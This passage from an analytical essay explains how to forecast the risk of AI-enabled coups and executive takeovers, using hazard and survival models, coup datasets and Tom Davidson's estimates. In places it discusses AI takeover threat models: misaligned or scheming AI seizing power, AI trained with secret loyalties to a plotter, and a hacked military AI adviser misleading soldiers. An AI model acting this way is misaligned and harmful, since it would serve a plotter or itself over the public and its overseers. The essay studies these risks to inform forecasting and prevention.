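If the ratio between the hazards changes over time, the forecaster works out each year separately, allowing for the chance that one of the events has already happened, and adds up the results. The effect of the competing risk depends on the size of the hazards, as these five-year figures show:

| Human takeover, per year | Loss of control, per year | Ignoring loss of control | Allowing for it |
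|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 4% | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 43.2% |

The probability of a human takeover also depends on which threat emerges first. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI can scheme on its own behalf, because a company could devote a huge research effort to training an AI to pass specific tests, while a scheming AI would have to work out how to pass them unaided. If the 20% hazard of losing control began two years after the window opened, the probability of a human takeover would be 56% instead of 43%.

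The harder problem is that the two hazards, human takeover and AI takeover, are probably linked. In the online discussion of Forethought's 2025 report, one commenter suggested that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that causes most of the danger. Another replied that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. If the AI handed power to the plotter anyway, that would suggest that alignment was going well and that an AI takeover had been unlikely. A third doubted this because a misaligned AI might find a human ruler useful for a while and take over later.

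If the second commenter is right, a forecaster should estimate the chance of human takeover separately for worlds where AI is aligned and worlds where it isn't. If that chance is 20% in aligned worlds and 5% in misaligned ones, and the chance of alignment is 70%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%. With these numbers, a higher chance of alignment would raise the risk of human takeover. Filan similarly told Davidson that an executive who fears his AI may be secretly misaligned has a reason not to use it for a coup. Davidson agreed that such fears would make companies hesitate, but he doubted that companies would be worried enough.

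The third commenter's case also needs a rule for what counts as a successful takeover. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day threshold, a human takeover would count as successful even if the plotter's AI overthrew him on the eighth day. For a forecast about lasting control, a longer test makes more sense, such as whether the AI systems still obey the new ruler a year later.

### Probability given a window and probability by a date

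"A 10% chance of an AI-enabled takeover" can mean 10% if the window opens, or 10% by a certain year. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% if the window opens, and the window has a 60% chance of opening before 2050. The probability of a takeover by 2050 is then 0.6 × 10% = 6%, if any window that opens also closes by then. If the window might still be open in 2050, some of the 10% falls after that date and the probability is below 6%. An ordinary takeover could also happen outside the window, but at Treisman's Polity rate for the United States this adds only about 0.4 percentage points per decade.

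Davidson's estimate shows how easily the two get confused. He gave Filan a figure of 10% for the United States, which he called "very made up", and attached no date. He took it as fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI, then multiplied a roughly 40% chance that a leader decides to do something egregious by a roughly 40% chance that the plan works, which gives 16%. That reasoning makes the 10% close to a probability given a window. He also wondered whether it should be higher, since companies and heads of state offer separate routes.

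The show notes for another interview with him that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), put the likelihood at 10% over the next 30 years. If that is a calendar probability, and the chance of a window opening and closing in those 30 years is 60%, the probability given a window is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 16.7%. Spreading the same 10% evenly over 30 years gives a hazard of 0.35% a year, or 1.7% for a five-year period. If nearly all the risk falls inside a five-year window, the 1.7% figure would badly understate the risk during that window.

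### Using a distribution of start dates and lengths

A single start date hides most of the uncertainty. It is better to list several possible dates and lengths, give each a probability, calculate the risk for each combination and take the weighted average. Suppose the hazard inside the window is 3% a year, the window lasts either two years or six with equal probability, and the forecast runs to the end of 2036. The start dates and their probabilities here are only illustrative:

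| Window opens at the start of | Probability | Years of exposure by the end of 2036 | Risk by then, if it opens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 2 or 6 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| 2033 | 25% | 2 or 4 | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| 2036 | 15% | 1 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Later or never | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **4.8%** |

Multiplying the 60% chance that the window opens by the 11.1% risk over a full window gives 6.7%. This is too high because a window that opens late is still open when the forecast ends, so only part of its risk falls within the forecast.

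Averaging the two window lengths before calculating the risk always overstates it, because each extra year adds less risk than the one before. The correct method is to calculate the risk for each length and then average the results. The difference is small when the hazard is low, as in the present case, where the four-year average length gives a risk of 11.3% and the correct figure is 11.1%. At a hazard of 30% a year, the two figures are 70% and 64%. This does not apply to a single decisive opportunity, whose risk does not grow with the length of the window.

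A forecaster can take the start dates from surveys, but this also involves judgement because respondents usually give only a few points, such as a 50% chance by 2050. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The window's start date and length are unlikely to be independent. An early opening probably means fast progress, which leaves less time to prepare safeguards, so the early rows in a table like this may need a higher hazard as well as a different length.

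### When AI progress is the better clock

Calendar years are a good measure of the window for elections, court cases, legislation and military procurement, which would take about as long as before unless AI sped them up too. Some steps depend on new generations of models, such as passing a secret loyalty from one model to the next or building a decisive lead over rivals, and for these the window is better measured by AI progress.

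If a forecaster judges that the hazard is 1% for each year's worth of AI progress at the earlier pace, then three calendar years at twice that pace contain six years' worth of progress and carry a risk of 5.8%. A hazard of 1% per calendar year would give 3.0%. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace gives 3.2% to 8.3%. This method already accounts for faster progress, so including it in the hazard multiplier as well would count it twice.

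The clock should measure AI capability, not the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic may require its researchers to work about ten times as fast. Progress also depends on computing power, and new ideas get harder to find. Using the tenfold figure would count three calendar years as thirty and raise the risk in the example to 26%.

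A forecast can use both clocks. Suppose that at the earlier pace AI would take three years to go from automating research to outperforming experts in cyber operations and strategy, and that a legislature needs two years to pass binding safeguards. If both start together, the safeguards are in place a year before the window opens. If AI progresses twice as fast, the window opens after eighteen months, six months before the safeguards take effect.

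## Adjusting for time since the last coup or transition

The baseline of 0.03% to 0.3% a year for the United States is already adjusted downward for the age of its democracy. Treisman's models use years of democracy as a predictor, and the estimate from zero events includes only long-established democracies. How large the adjustment should be, and whether it should apply during a period of rapid AI change, depends on why countries tend to become safer with time.

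A constant hazard does not account for the tendency of coup risk to fall with time since the last coup. At 2% a year, it gives a 9.5% chance of a coup over five years both to a country that had a coup last year and to one that has gone fifty years without one. That is probably too low for the first country and too high for the second.

In *Dynamics of Political Systems*, Buchheim and Ulbricht (2018) measured how a regime's risk of falling changes with its age, using data from 155 countries between 1946 and 2010. They treat a regime as one unbroken period of rule by the same group, so a coup that replaces one general with another from the same junta does not end it. Regimes fell to revolts at an average rate of 2.1% a year, counting coups, popular uprisings and struggles between factions as revolts. New regimes were about three times as likely to fall this way as regimes more than ten years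 old. Statisticians use the term duration dependence when the hazard changes with the time since the last event or since the regime began.

### The coup trap

In a coup trap, one coup raises the chance of another soon after. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, looked for this pattern in 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, so a country that has had one may have another because it is still poor, and the coups may be part of the reason it is poor. They therefore allowed for effects of poverty on coups and of coups on poverty. Poverty strongly raised the chance of a coup, but a past coup also raised it, even after they accounted for poverty. They found little evidence that coups slowed income growth, so the trap does not seem to work by making countries poorer.

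Unless a comparison of countries with and without recent coups adjusts for income, the effect of poverty could easily look like an effect of the earlier coup. The Globalist cites a "classic study" in which each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. Five doublings, for example from $2,000 to $64,000, would leave between 8% and 0.2% of the original risk, if the relationship held that far.

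Treisman's breakdown models give a rough idea of the size of the effect. On Polity's measure, each earlier breakdown multiplied the hazard of losing democracy to a coup by about 12, and to an executive takeover by about 3.5. The standard error for the coup figure implies a 95% range of roughly 3 to 55. The coup figure was only 1.8 with Freedom House data and 1.5 with LIED data, and neither dataset showed an increase for executive takeovers. None of the results from these two datasets was statistically significant.

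His models count an earlier breakdown equally whether it happened eight years ago or eighty. That makes sense if breakdowns reveal a permanent weakness, but not if the danger fades. A forecaster who thinks it fades can add a temporary excess to the long-run hazard:

**h(t) = h₀ × (1 + a × 2^(−t/d))**

Here h₀ is the long-run hazard, t is the number of years since the coup, a is the excess hazard just after the coup as a multiple of h₀, and d is the number of years the excess takes to halve. Suppose the long-run hazard is 2% a year, a coup triples it at first (a = 2), and the excess halves every three years. The five-year risk is 19.6% immediately after the coup and 10.6% ten years later, compared with 9.5% with no excess. The tripling is in line with Buchheim and Ulbricht's figure for new regimes, but the three-year half-life is only an illustration.

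The United States has had no successful coup, so the coup trap matters to a US forecast mainly if a coup happens during the forecast period. If loyal forces reversed that coup after a few weeks, the risk of another coup could still be higher for the rest of the period.

### Calculating with a hazard that falls

In the Weibull model, which Treisman used, the cumulative hazard after t years is:

**H(t) = (λt)^k**

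The parameter λ sets the timescale and k sets the shape. The hazard at time t is the slope of this curve, kλ(λt)^(k−1). It falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. λ is the annual hazard only when k = 1.

A state that has already had s quiet years has survived the hazard up to that point, so the forecaster subtracts it. The probability of the event in the next T years is:

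**P = 1 − exp(−[(λ(s + T))^k − (λs)^k])**

With k = 0.5, λ = 0.05 and a five-year window, the bracketed term after one year without an event is √0.30 − √0.05 = 0.324, which gives a probability of 28%. After fifty years without an event, the term is √2.75 − √2.50 = 0.077, and the probability is 7%.

| Quiet years so far | Probability in the next five years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 15% |
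| 50 | 7% |
| 200 | 4% |

A constant hazard of 5% a year would give 22% in every row.

The curve's smoothness is an assumption. With k = 0.5, the hazard halves each time the number of quiet years quadruples, indefinitely. Hardly any democracies have lasted 200 years, so the last row depends almost entirely on how risk changed among much younger ones. Treisman's models also include the logarithm of years of democracy as a separate predictor, so age enters them twice and the coefficient on that predictor does not give the whole effect of age.

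### Why older regimes fall less often

Sorting can make risk appear to fall with age even if no country becomes safer, because fragile states fail early and sturdy ones remain. Suppose there are 100 new democracies, of which 50 are fragile, with a hazard of 10% a year, and 50 are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. The average hazard is 5.5% at the start. After twenty years, about 7 fragile and 41 sturdy democracies remain, and their average hazard is 2.3%. After fifty years, it is 1.1%.

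In true duration dependence, by contrast, the passing of time makes each state safer. In Buchheim and Ulbricht's model of how this could happen, the rulers know how vulnerable the regime is, but outsiders have to infer it from past events. The chance that a revolt succeeds is the regime's vulnerability multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of people who join and is zero if nobody does. Each year without a successful revolt makes outsiders more confident that the regime is strong, so fewer of them join the next revolt, which can protect even a weak regime.

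The fitted model closely reproduces the observed fall in risk. That makes the mechanism plausible, but sorting could produce a similar curve. Reforms in the model also differ greatly in fragility from the outset. More than 80% of reforms that give political power to between 75% and 85% of the population fail within 25 periods, compared with 12% of those that initially include more than 95%.

Researchers can test for sorting by controlling for traits that might make a country fragile. The decline that Buchheim and Ulbricht found persisted when they controlled for region and for how democratic the regime was, as did the coup trap when Londregan and Poole controlled for income. Adding inequality, state capacity and oil income to Treisman's models raised the hazard ratio for earlier breakdowns from 4.4 to 5.6 on Polity's measure and lowered it from 2.9 to 2.6 on V-Dem's, although the samples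 also shrank by about 40%. Sorting on these traits therefore can't be the whole explanation.

But researchers can control only for what they can measure. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, use past coups as one of three indicators of a country's underlying vulnerability, alongside the strength of its civil society and the legitimacy of its regime. They treat a past coup largely as a symptom of this vulnerability, which they distinguish from the short-term crises that trigger coups. *The Coup Trap*, a 2025 overview, combines the two explanations: lasting traits such as low economic development keep some states at high risk, and each coup raises that risk further.

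Coups became rarer worldwide over the same decades in which the surviving democracies grew older, so part of the apparent effect of age may reflect that worldwide trend. Sorting and true duration dependence probably both contribute to the decline in risk with age, but the data do not show how much each one explains.

### Consolidated and transitional democracies

Political scientists call a democracy consolidated when it is no longer at serious risk of reverting to authoritarian rule. Survival alone does not prove consolidation, because a democracy may have survived through luck. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) therefore uses a model that divides democracies into consolidated ones, which will not revert, and transitional ones, which can. Nobody can directly observe which group a democracy belongs to, so the model estimates the probability that it is consolidated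 from its characteristics and how long it has lasted. Medical statisticians use similar models when some patients are cured and others will relapse.

In a simplified version, a share c of democracies is consolidated from the start and the rest face a constant hazard h. The probability that a democracy is still transitional after s quiet years is:

**q = (1 − c)exp(−hs) / [c + (1 − c)exp(−hs)]**

Its risk over the next T years is q × (1 − exp(−hT)). If half of all democracies are consolidated and the others have a hazard of 5% a year, the results are:

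| Quiet years so far | Chance it is still transitional | Probability of breakdown in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Svolik found that a country's economic development, type of democratic executive and type of authoritarian past affected *whether* its democracy consolidated, but only economic recessions were associated with *when* a transitional democracy failed. He concluded that many existing democracies were consolidated, and that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of early failure and overestimated the risk of late failure. If so, an average hazard is too low for new democracies and too high for old ones.

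Svolik's and Treisman's models differ on how a shock affects an old democracy. In Treisman's models, a shock multiplies every country's hazard, even if that hazard is very small. He calculated that the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the country's hazard to Chile's level in 1972, the year before the Chilean coup, and even that was only 11%. In Svolik's model, no recession would endanger a consolidated democracy.

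The same difference changes the effect of a hazard multiplier for AI. For the democracy with fifty quiet years in the table, multiplying the average hazard by ten raises the five-year risk from 1.7% to 15.6%. If the multiplier applies only to transitional democracies, the risk rises to 7.0%, and no multiplier can raise it above 7.6%, the probability that the democracy is transitional. The risk could exceed 7.6% only if AI made consolidated democracies vulnerable again.

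### Protection against coups but not executive takeovers

Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, looked for a change point, an age at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low, rather than dividing democracies into two groups. He analyzed coups and executive takeovers separately and found that new democracies consolidated against coups but not against executive takeovers. Treisman cites this study as evidence that democracies' chances of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years.

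An example with invented rates shows why the separation matters. Suppose a young democracy has an annual hazard of 2% from coups and 1% from executive takeovers, and that the coup hazard falls by 90% when the democracy is 20 years old.

| | Coups | Executive takeovers | Total | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before age 20 | 2% | 1% | 3% | 13.9% |
| After age 20 | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
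| After age 20, if the drop wrongly applies to both | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Applying the drop to both routes gives an estimate of about a quarter of the actual risk. Executive takeovers also make up a larger share of the risk as a democracy ages, rising from a third in the young democracy to five sixths in the old one.

The evidence on whether a democracy's age protects it against executive takeovers is mixed. In Treisman's Polity model, longer experience of democracy was associated with a lower hazard of both kinds of breakdown. Results from his other datasets pointed the same way but were mostly not statistically significant, and he says only that experience "may help against both types". His disagreement with Svolik may come partly from method, because a gradual decline in the hazard would show up in Treisman's models without producing the sharp drop that Svolik was looking for.

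Rau and Stokes's finding that older democracies were no safer from erosion supports Svolik. Two of the oldest democracies to fail also support him, because neither lost that status through a coup. Venezuela had been a democracy for 51 years when LIED stopped counting it as one in 2008, and India for 43 years when V-Dem did so in 2019. A forecaster can therefore, with some confidence, assign older democracies a much lower probability of a coup, but should lower their probability of an executive takeover much less, or not at all.

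### Choosing when to start the clock

All these models need a starting date, and for the United States that date varies by well over a century between datasets. As of 2018, the age of US democracy was 218 years in Polity but 98 in V-Dem, which starts counting after women gained the vote, and only 50 on V-Dem's stricter measure of liberal democracy. In a Weibull model with k = 0.5, the hazard after 50 years is about twice the hazard after 218.

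The choice of starting date mattered more when American democracy was younger. Treisman's V-Dem model treats the United States of the early 1930s as a democracy little more than a decade old, which, together with the Depression, raises its estimated risk of breakdown to as high as 1 in 8 a year. By 2018 the effect of the starting date had mostly faded, and Treisman argues that the country would be well protected even if its democracy were dated from the 1970s, after the civil rights movement. About two thirds to three quarters of past breakdowns, depending on the dataset, happened in democracies that were both under 20 years old and below $10,000 in income per person.

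A survival model records periods when American democracy seemed at risk simply as years without a breakdown. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* examines five earlier periods when many Americans feared for their democracy, and looks for four threats in each: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and the expansion of executive power. Treisman's Polity estimates also rise to about 1 in 25 a year at several points in the nineteenth century. Surviving these periods could be evidence of sturdiness or of luck, and a forecaster who suspects luck should give less weight to the length of the record.

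For China, the leader's time in office is more relevant than the age of the regime, because the event of interest is a leader escaping his colleagues' control. Buchheim and Ulbricht cite several studies in which leaders became less likely to lose power the longer they held it. This is also duration dependence, but it is not reassuring, because a long quiet spell under one leader may mean that his colleagues are losing the ability to remove him.

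### Whether a quiet record still counts

If AI removes the need for human cooperation, a forecaster has to decide whether a long record without breakdowns is still a reason to expect safety.

One view is that a democracy's age still protects it. Old democracies have courts, parties, a press and civil society that have survived many crises, and most AI-enabled routes to power would still have to get past them. A president who wants an army of loyal robots needs a legislature to fund it and officials to buy it, and they can refuse while that can still stop him. A forecaster who accepts this view keeps the low historical baseline and accounts for AI with a separate multiplier.

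The opposing answer is that if soldiers' loyalty kept coups rare in mature democracies, two centuries without one provide little evidence about a plotter who doesn't need soldiers. In that case, the forecaster should drop the age discount and start from the hazard of a state to which the discount never applied.

Whether a long quiet record still predicts low risk under transformative AI depends on whether the protection behind it relies on people whom AI could replace. Knowing whether sorting or true duration dependence produced the record would not settle this. If sorting did, because the states that survived had unusually loyal armies, automating the army would remove that advantage. If true duration dependence did, because judges and voters grew used to defending the constitution, much of that protection could remain. But in Buchheim and Ulbricht's mechanism, age protects a regime by discouraging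 people from joining a revolt, which would not help against a plotter who needs nobody to join.

Wealth raises the same problem. *Why Democracies Survive* puts the emphasis on socioeconomic conditions, which could still protect a state after its age had stopped doing so. The estimates already derived from Treisman and from Brownlee and Miao give three possible baselines for the United States:

| What still protects the country | Hazard per year | Probability over five years |
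|---|---|---|
| Its age and its wealth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Its wealth only | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| Neither | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The middle row uses the hazard implied for democracies with incomes of $20,000, whatever their age, and the last row uses the average for all electoral democracies. The last row could be too high, because it assumes that none of America's particular strengths would survive, or too low, because plotters in the average democracy still needed human help.

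A forecaster who is unsure which row applies can take a weighted average of them. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give a five-year probability of 1.5%, more than three quarters of which comes from the last row. The weight on that row therefore deserves the most thought, even if it is small.

The case for dropping the age discount is strongest for coups, and it gets stronger as armies automate. Until autonomous systems make up a large share of combat units, a plotter who relies on force still needs soldiers, so their record of loyalty still matters. If autonomous systems reach that share three years into a five-year window, the forecaster could use 0.04% a year for the first three years and 1.2% a year for the last two, which gives about 2.5% over the whole window. The higher rate would apply sooner if a plotter could seize power by hacking alone. For executive takeovers, there may be little or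 no age discount to drop, so the forecaster has to use the multiplier to account for nearly all of AI's effect.

Dropping the discount raises the estimate thirtyfold, from 0.04% to 1.2%, because soldiers' loyalty is no longer assumed to protect the state. Multiplying the 1.2% by a full allowance for AI replacing soldiers would count the loss of that protection twice. The multiplier should therefore cover only the advantage that an AI-equipped plotter would have over plotters in an average democracy, who still had to find people to help them.

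## Setting a multiplier for the loss of dependence on people

Once a forecaster has chosen a baseline hazard, the next choice is how far AI raises or lowers it. If h₀(t) is the baseline hazard and m is the hazard multiplier, the adjusted hazard is:

**h(t) = m × h₀(t)**

This is a proportional-hazards model, and Treisman's models have the same form. He could estimate his multipliers from data on both rich and poor democracies, but no past state had AI that could replace its army, so we have to set m mostly by argument.

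A constant m multiplies the cumulative hazard too. If P₀ is the probability of a takeover without AI and P is the probability with it over the same period, then:

**P = 1 − (1 − P₀)^m**, which gives **m = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − P₀)**

Applying a multiplier of 10 to a baseline probability of 1% gives 9.6%. The second version is useful for working out what multiplier someone's two probabilities imply.

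In this model, AI scales up existing risk. If one country's hazard is fifty times another's, it stays fifty times as high, and a hazard of zero stays at zero. With a single m, AI also has the same effect in every year of the window. If the effect grows, the forecaster can give each year its own multiplier and add up the yearly hazards. With a baseline of 0.1% a year and multipliers of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 over five years, the cumulative hazard is 0.1% × 38, or 3.8%, and the probability is 3.7%.

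### More attempts or more successes

The hazard of a successful takeover is the rate of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. The multiplier splits the same way:

**m = m(attempts) × m(success)**

About half of past coup attempts succeeded, so even if every attempt succeeded, the same number of attempts would produce only about twice as many successful coups. Anyone who thinks AI would make successful coups twenty times as likely must therefore expect at least ten times as many attempts.

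The limit is higher for events that usually fail. If only one attempt in ten would succeed in a rich democracy, the success part of the multiplier could be as large as 10. For executive takeovers, a forecaster can treat each spell of democratic erosion as an attempt. The published estimates of the share of spells that end in breakdown are 1 in 23, 8 in 30 and more than two thirds, which give limits of 23, 3.75 and less than 1.5. The dispute over those estimates therefore also affects how much AI could raise the risk by helping leaders complete takeovers they had already begun.

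Plotters choose when to act, which complicates the split. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In a simple version of this reasoning, a plotter who gains b from success and loses k from failure acts once the chance of success reaches k/(b + k). If the gain equals the loss, that threshold is one half. AI that made coups easier would then bring more plotters up to the threshold, while the success rate stayed near one half.

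AI could even lower the success rate. If nobody could trace an AI's secret loyalty back to the executive who ordered it, the executive would lose less by failing, and an attempt would be worth making at a lower chance of success. When the gain from success is four times the loss from failure, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance above 20%. There would be more attempts, but a smaller share would succeed, so m(success) would be below 1.

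The long-run trend fits Capozza's account. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, roughly half of them successful, and four or five a year in the first years after 2010. The success rate over the whole period since 1950 is also about half. Individual countries fit less well. On Powell and Thyne's list, Venezuela had 13 attempts and no successes, which would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of happening if each attempt had an even chance. Venezuela stands out partly because it is the most extreme of many countries, but the odds are long enough to suggest that some plotters misjudge their prospects. Still, whatever made coups rarer after the 1970s seems to have worked mainly by reducing attempts, so a large multiplier would probably have to come mostly from more attempts.

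### What people contribute to a coup

Plotters who need human help risk being exposed before the takeover begins. Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) points out that they have to organise it without alerting loyal colleagues or the security services. Every recruit might also inform on them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of informing, a plot with twenty recruits stays secret 36% of the time and a plot with three recruits 86% of the time.

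The known plots that failed before an attempt are too few to justify a large multiplier. The Cline Center's list has 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt and 880 coups that went ahead. If all of those conspiracies had gone ahead, there would have been about a third more attempts. A much larger increase would have to come from would-be plotters who never tried because they expected others to refuse.

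During a coup, plotters depend on soldiers joining whoever seems to be winning. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He rejects the idea that coups are battles won by the stronger side, or elections among officers won by the more popular side. The officers he interviewed in Ghana mostly told him that they chose sides for their own sake and to protect their soldiers, and that their politics had little to do with it.

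The Soviet coup of 1991 shows that superior force is of little use to plotters who doubt their troops will obey. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, the junta had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's side. But Yeltsin's supporters spread the impression that soldiers were deserting, and the junta called off its attack on parliament because it became almost certain that its troops would disobey. Robots that were sure to obey would have removed that doubt.

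Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because they prevented other forces from intervening. In Ghana in 1979, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings overthrew a military government with a group of young officers. A 1967 attempt there nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the flow of information and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz takes this as evidence that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

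If Singh is right, a small automated force could be worth more than the same number of soldiers. Human soldiers would know that the machines would not defect, so they would have another reason to expect the plotter to win, and therefore to stay out of the way. AI could also influence soldiers' expectations without replacing any of them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

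Orbach doubts that expectations about who will win explain everything. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the city centre, and some undecided officers had begun to think they might win. The rising collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down, because nobody important would defy him. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station but failed after President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that soldiers also care about who has the right to give orders and whom they might have to shoot. AI loyal to a plotter would remove those restraints too, so Orbach's objection weakens Singh's theory but doesn't make the loss of human soldiers less worrying.

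Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. They are good evidence about how plotters coordinate a coup, but weak evidence about how often an American plotter would try one.

### Whether a coordination model can supply the number

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a mathematical version of this coordination problem to the Cline Center's data. Their model treats each country-year as a game in two stages:

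1. People compare the benefits of a successful coup with the status quo. If the average benefit, b, is above zero, an attempt takes place.
2. Each potential participant gets a private, slightly inaccurate signal of how strong the regime is, and joins if it looks weak enough. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least as large as the regime's strength, θ.

A regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if 30% of potential participants join. One with a strength below 0 falls even if nobody does, and one above 1 survives even if everyone does. Baker and colleagues set the cost of joining a failed coup at 1. As the signals become very accurate, the strongest regime that people manage to overthrow has strength:

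**θ\* = b / (1 + b)**

If the benefit equals the cost, θ\* is one half. A regime with a strength of 0.7 then survives because too few participants trust the others to join, although 70% of them could bring it down.

This gives a way to estimate how replacing people would change the success rate. A plotter with enough loyal machines to stand in for every participant could overthrow any regime with a strength of up to 1. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues fitted, regime strength is normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 73% of regimes facing an attempt would fall. The success rate in their data is about 45%, so full replacement would multiply the chance of success by about 1.6. Baker and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it ignores any machines on the government's side.

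The attempts part of the multiplier cannot come from the model. Baker and colleagues assume that an attempt depends only on its benefits, so weakening a regime never leads to more attempts. In one simulation, which they present as an illustration, they increased coup-prevention measures by one standard deviation. The number of country-years with a coup attempt stayed at 398, as it had to under that assumption, while the number with a successful coup rose from 173 to about 200. They suggest that the measures appear harmful because governments already in danger are the ones that adopt them.

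Capozza instead assumes that plotters respond to their chance of success. That assumption is better here, because an executive or president who realises that nobody can stop a takeover has a new reason to try one.

There may also be a problem with how Baker and colleagues measure participation. They classify 198 country-years as having weak attempts, meaning narrow conspiracies. None of those attempts succeeded, while 71 of the 82 attempts with broad popular support did. The Cline Center's conspiracies, however, are plots that never became attempts, so they could not have succeeded. If the 198 are mostly such plots, their failure is almost no evidence of how often small forces succeed when they do act. Leaving out the 198 raises the success rate from 45% to 59% and lowers the limit on m(success) to 1.7.

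The coordination model therefore supports a success multiplier somewhere between 1 and 2 for coups. It leaves the rest of m to judgement.

### How automation can raise one hazard and lower another

Automation that helps a ruler take control can also protect that ruler from everyone else. Sudduth's *Who punishes the leader?* describes a dilemma for rulers who fight civil wars with human armies. They need a strong army to defeat the rebels, but a stronger army is also more dangerous to them. An army of robots that obeyed only the ruler would remove this dilemma.

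Even a small loyal force near the ruler seems to help protect against coups. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups between 1950 and 2017, finds that attempts were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely where a presidential guard served as a counterweight to the army. A robot guard could offer the same protection without the risk of guards switching sides.

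In the United States, the multiplier could be well above 1 for an executive takeover and below 1 for a coup by generals against the president. In China, automation could make it easier for a leader to escape his colleagues' control and harder for them to remove him afterwards. A single multiplier for every kind of coup would be wrong for at least one of these.

The lower hazard of removal is bad news if the ruler has seized power illegitimately. Suppose an autocrat's hazard of removal is normally 5% a year, which gives him a 37% chance of still being in power after twenty years. If automation cuts the hazard to 0.5%, his chance rises to 90%. Forethought argues that a ruler could replace even the supporters who helped in the takeover, leaving nobody with the power to object.

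Replacing supporters with AI may protect a ruler from coups only once the replacement is nearly complete. *Coups* (2025) uses a theory in which rulers stay in power by rewarding a group of essential supporters, and finds coups likely when that group is small or intermediate in size. A president who had replaced half of those supporters might therefore face a higher risk of a coup from the other half, who could expect to be replaced too.

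### Davidson's estimates with and without AI

Davidson came close to giving a value for m in July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*. He again guessed about 10% for the United States over the next 30 years, but also put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at about 2%.

If the 10% is the total risk, the two figures correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.1054 and 0.0202, so m is 5.2 when the added risk is spread evenly over the 30 years. If all the added risk falls within five years, the added hazard in those years is (0.1054 − 0.0202) ÷ 5, or 1.70% a year. Adding the baseline of 0.067% gives 1.77%, which is about 26 times the baseline.

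Davidson may also have meant the 10% as the risk from AI alone, with the 2% on top. That would make the total 11.8% and raise both multipliers:

| Meaning of the 10% | Added risk spread over 30 years | All the added risk within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, including the 2% | m = 5.2 | m = 26 |
| Risk from AI, on top of the 2% | m = 6.2 | m = 32 |

The choice between the columns matters far more than the choice between the rows. Davidson's reasoning is closer to the right-hand column. When the interviewer asked about the next five years, he gave no number but said he would see no risk on that timescale if AI were not going to speed up its own research. He described a scenario in which AI automates its own research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and the takeover follows a year after that.

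He offered his figures as guesses. His baseline of 0.067% a year falls within the historical range of 0.03% to 0.3% for an American breakdown, but there is no comparable check on the 10%. That figure depends on his expectation of fast progress and his view that the United States is currently doing little to constrain AI companies or the president, so someone who disagreed about those would have little reason to adopt his multiplier.

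### Reasons for a small multiplier

AI could protect a democracy as well as threaten it. Davidson suggested in the same interview that AI systems in government and the army could follow the law instead of one person's orders, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. He thinks they could make democracy much more robust than it is today. People who value democracy sometimes sacrifice it for their careers, parties or causes, but AI trained to uphold the constitution might not. If AI of this kind replaced most soldiers and officials, m could fall below 1.

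This depends on what the AI does when the law is unclear. Forethought warns that a president might persuade a military to buy robots that follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority. During a constitutional crisis, when the robots' behaviour would matter most, courts and legislatures may also disagree about what the law requires.

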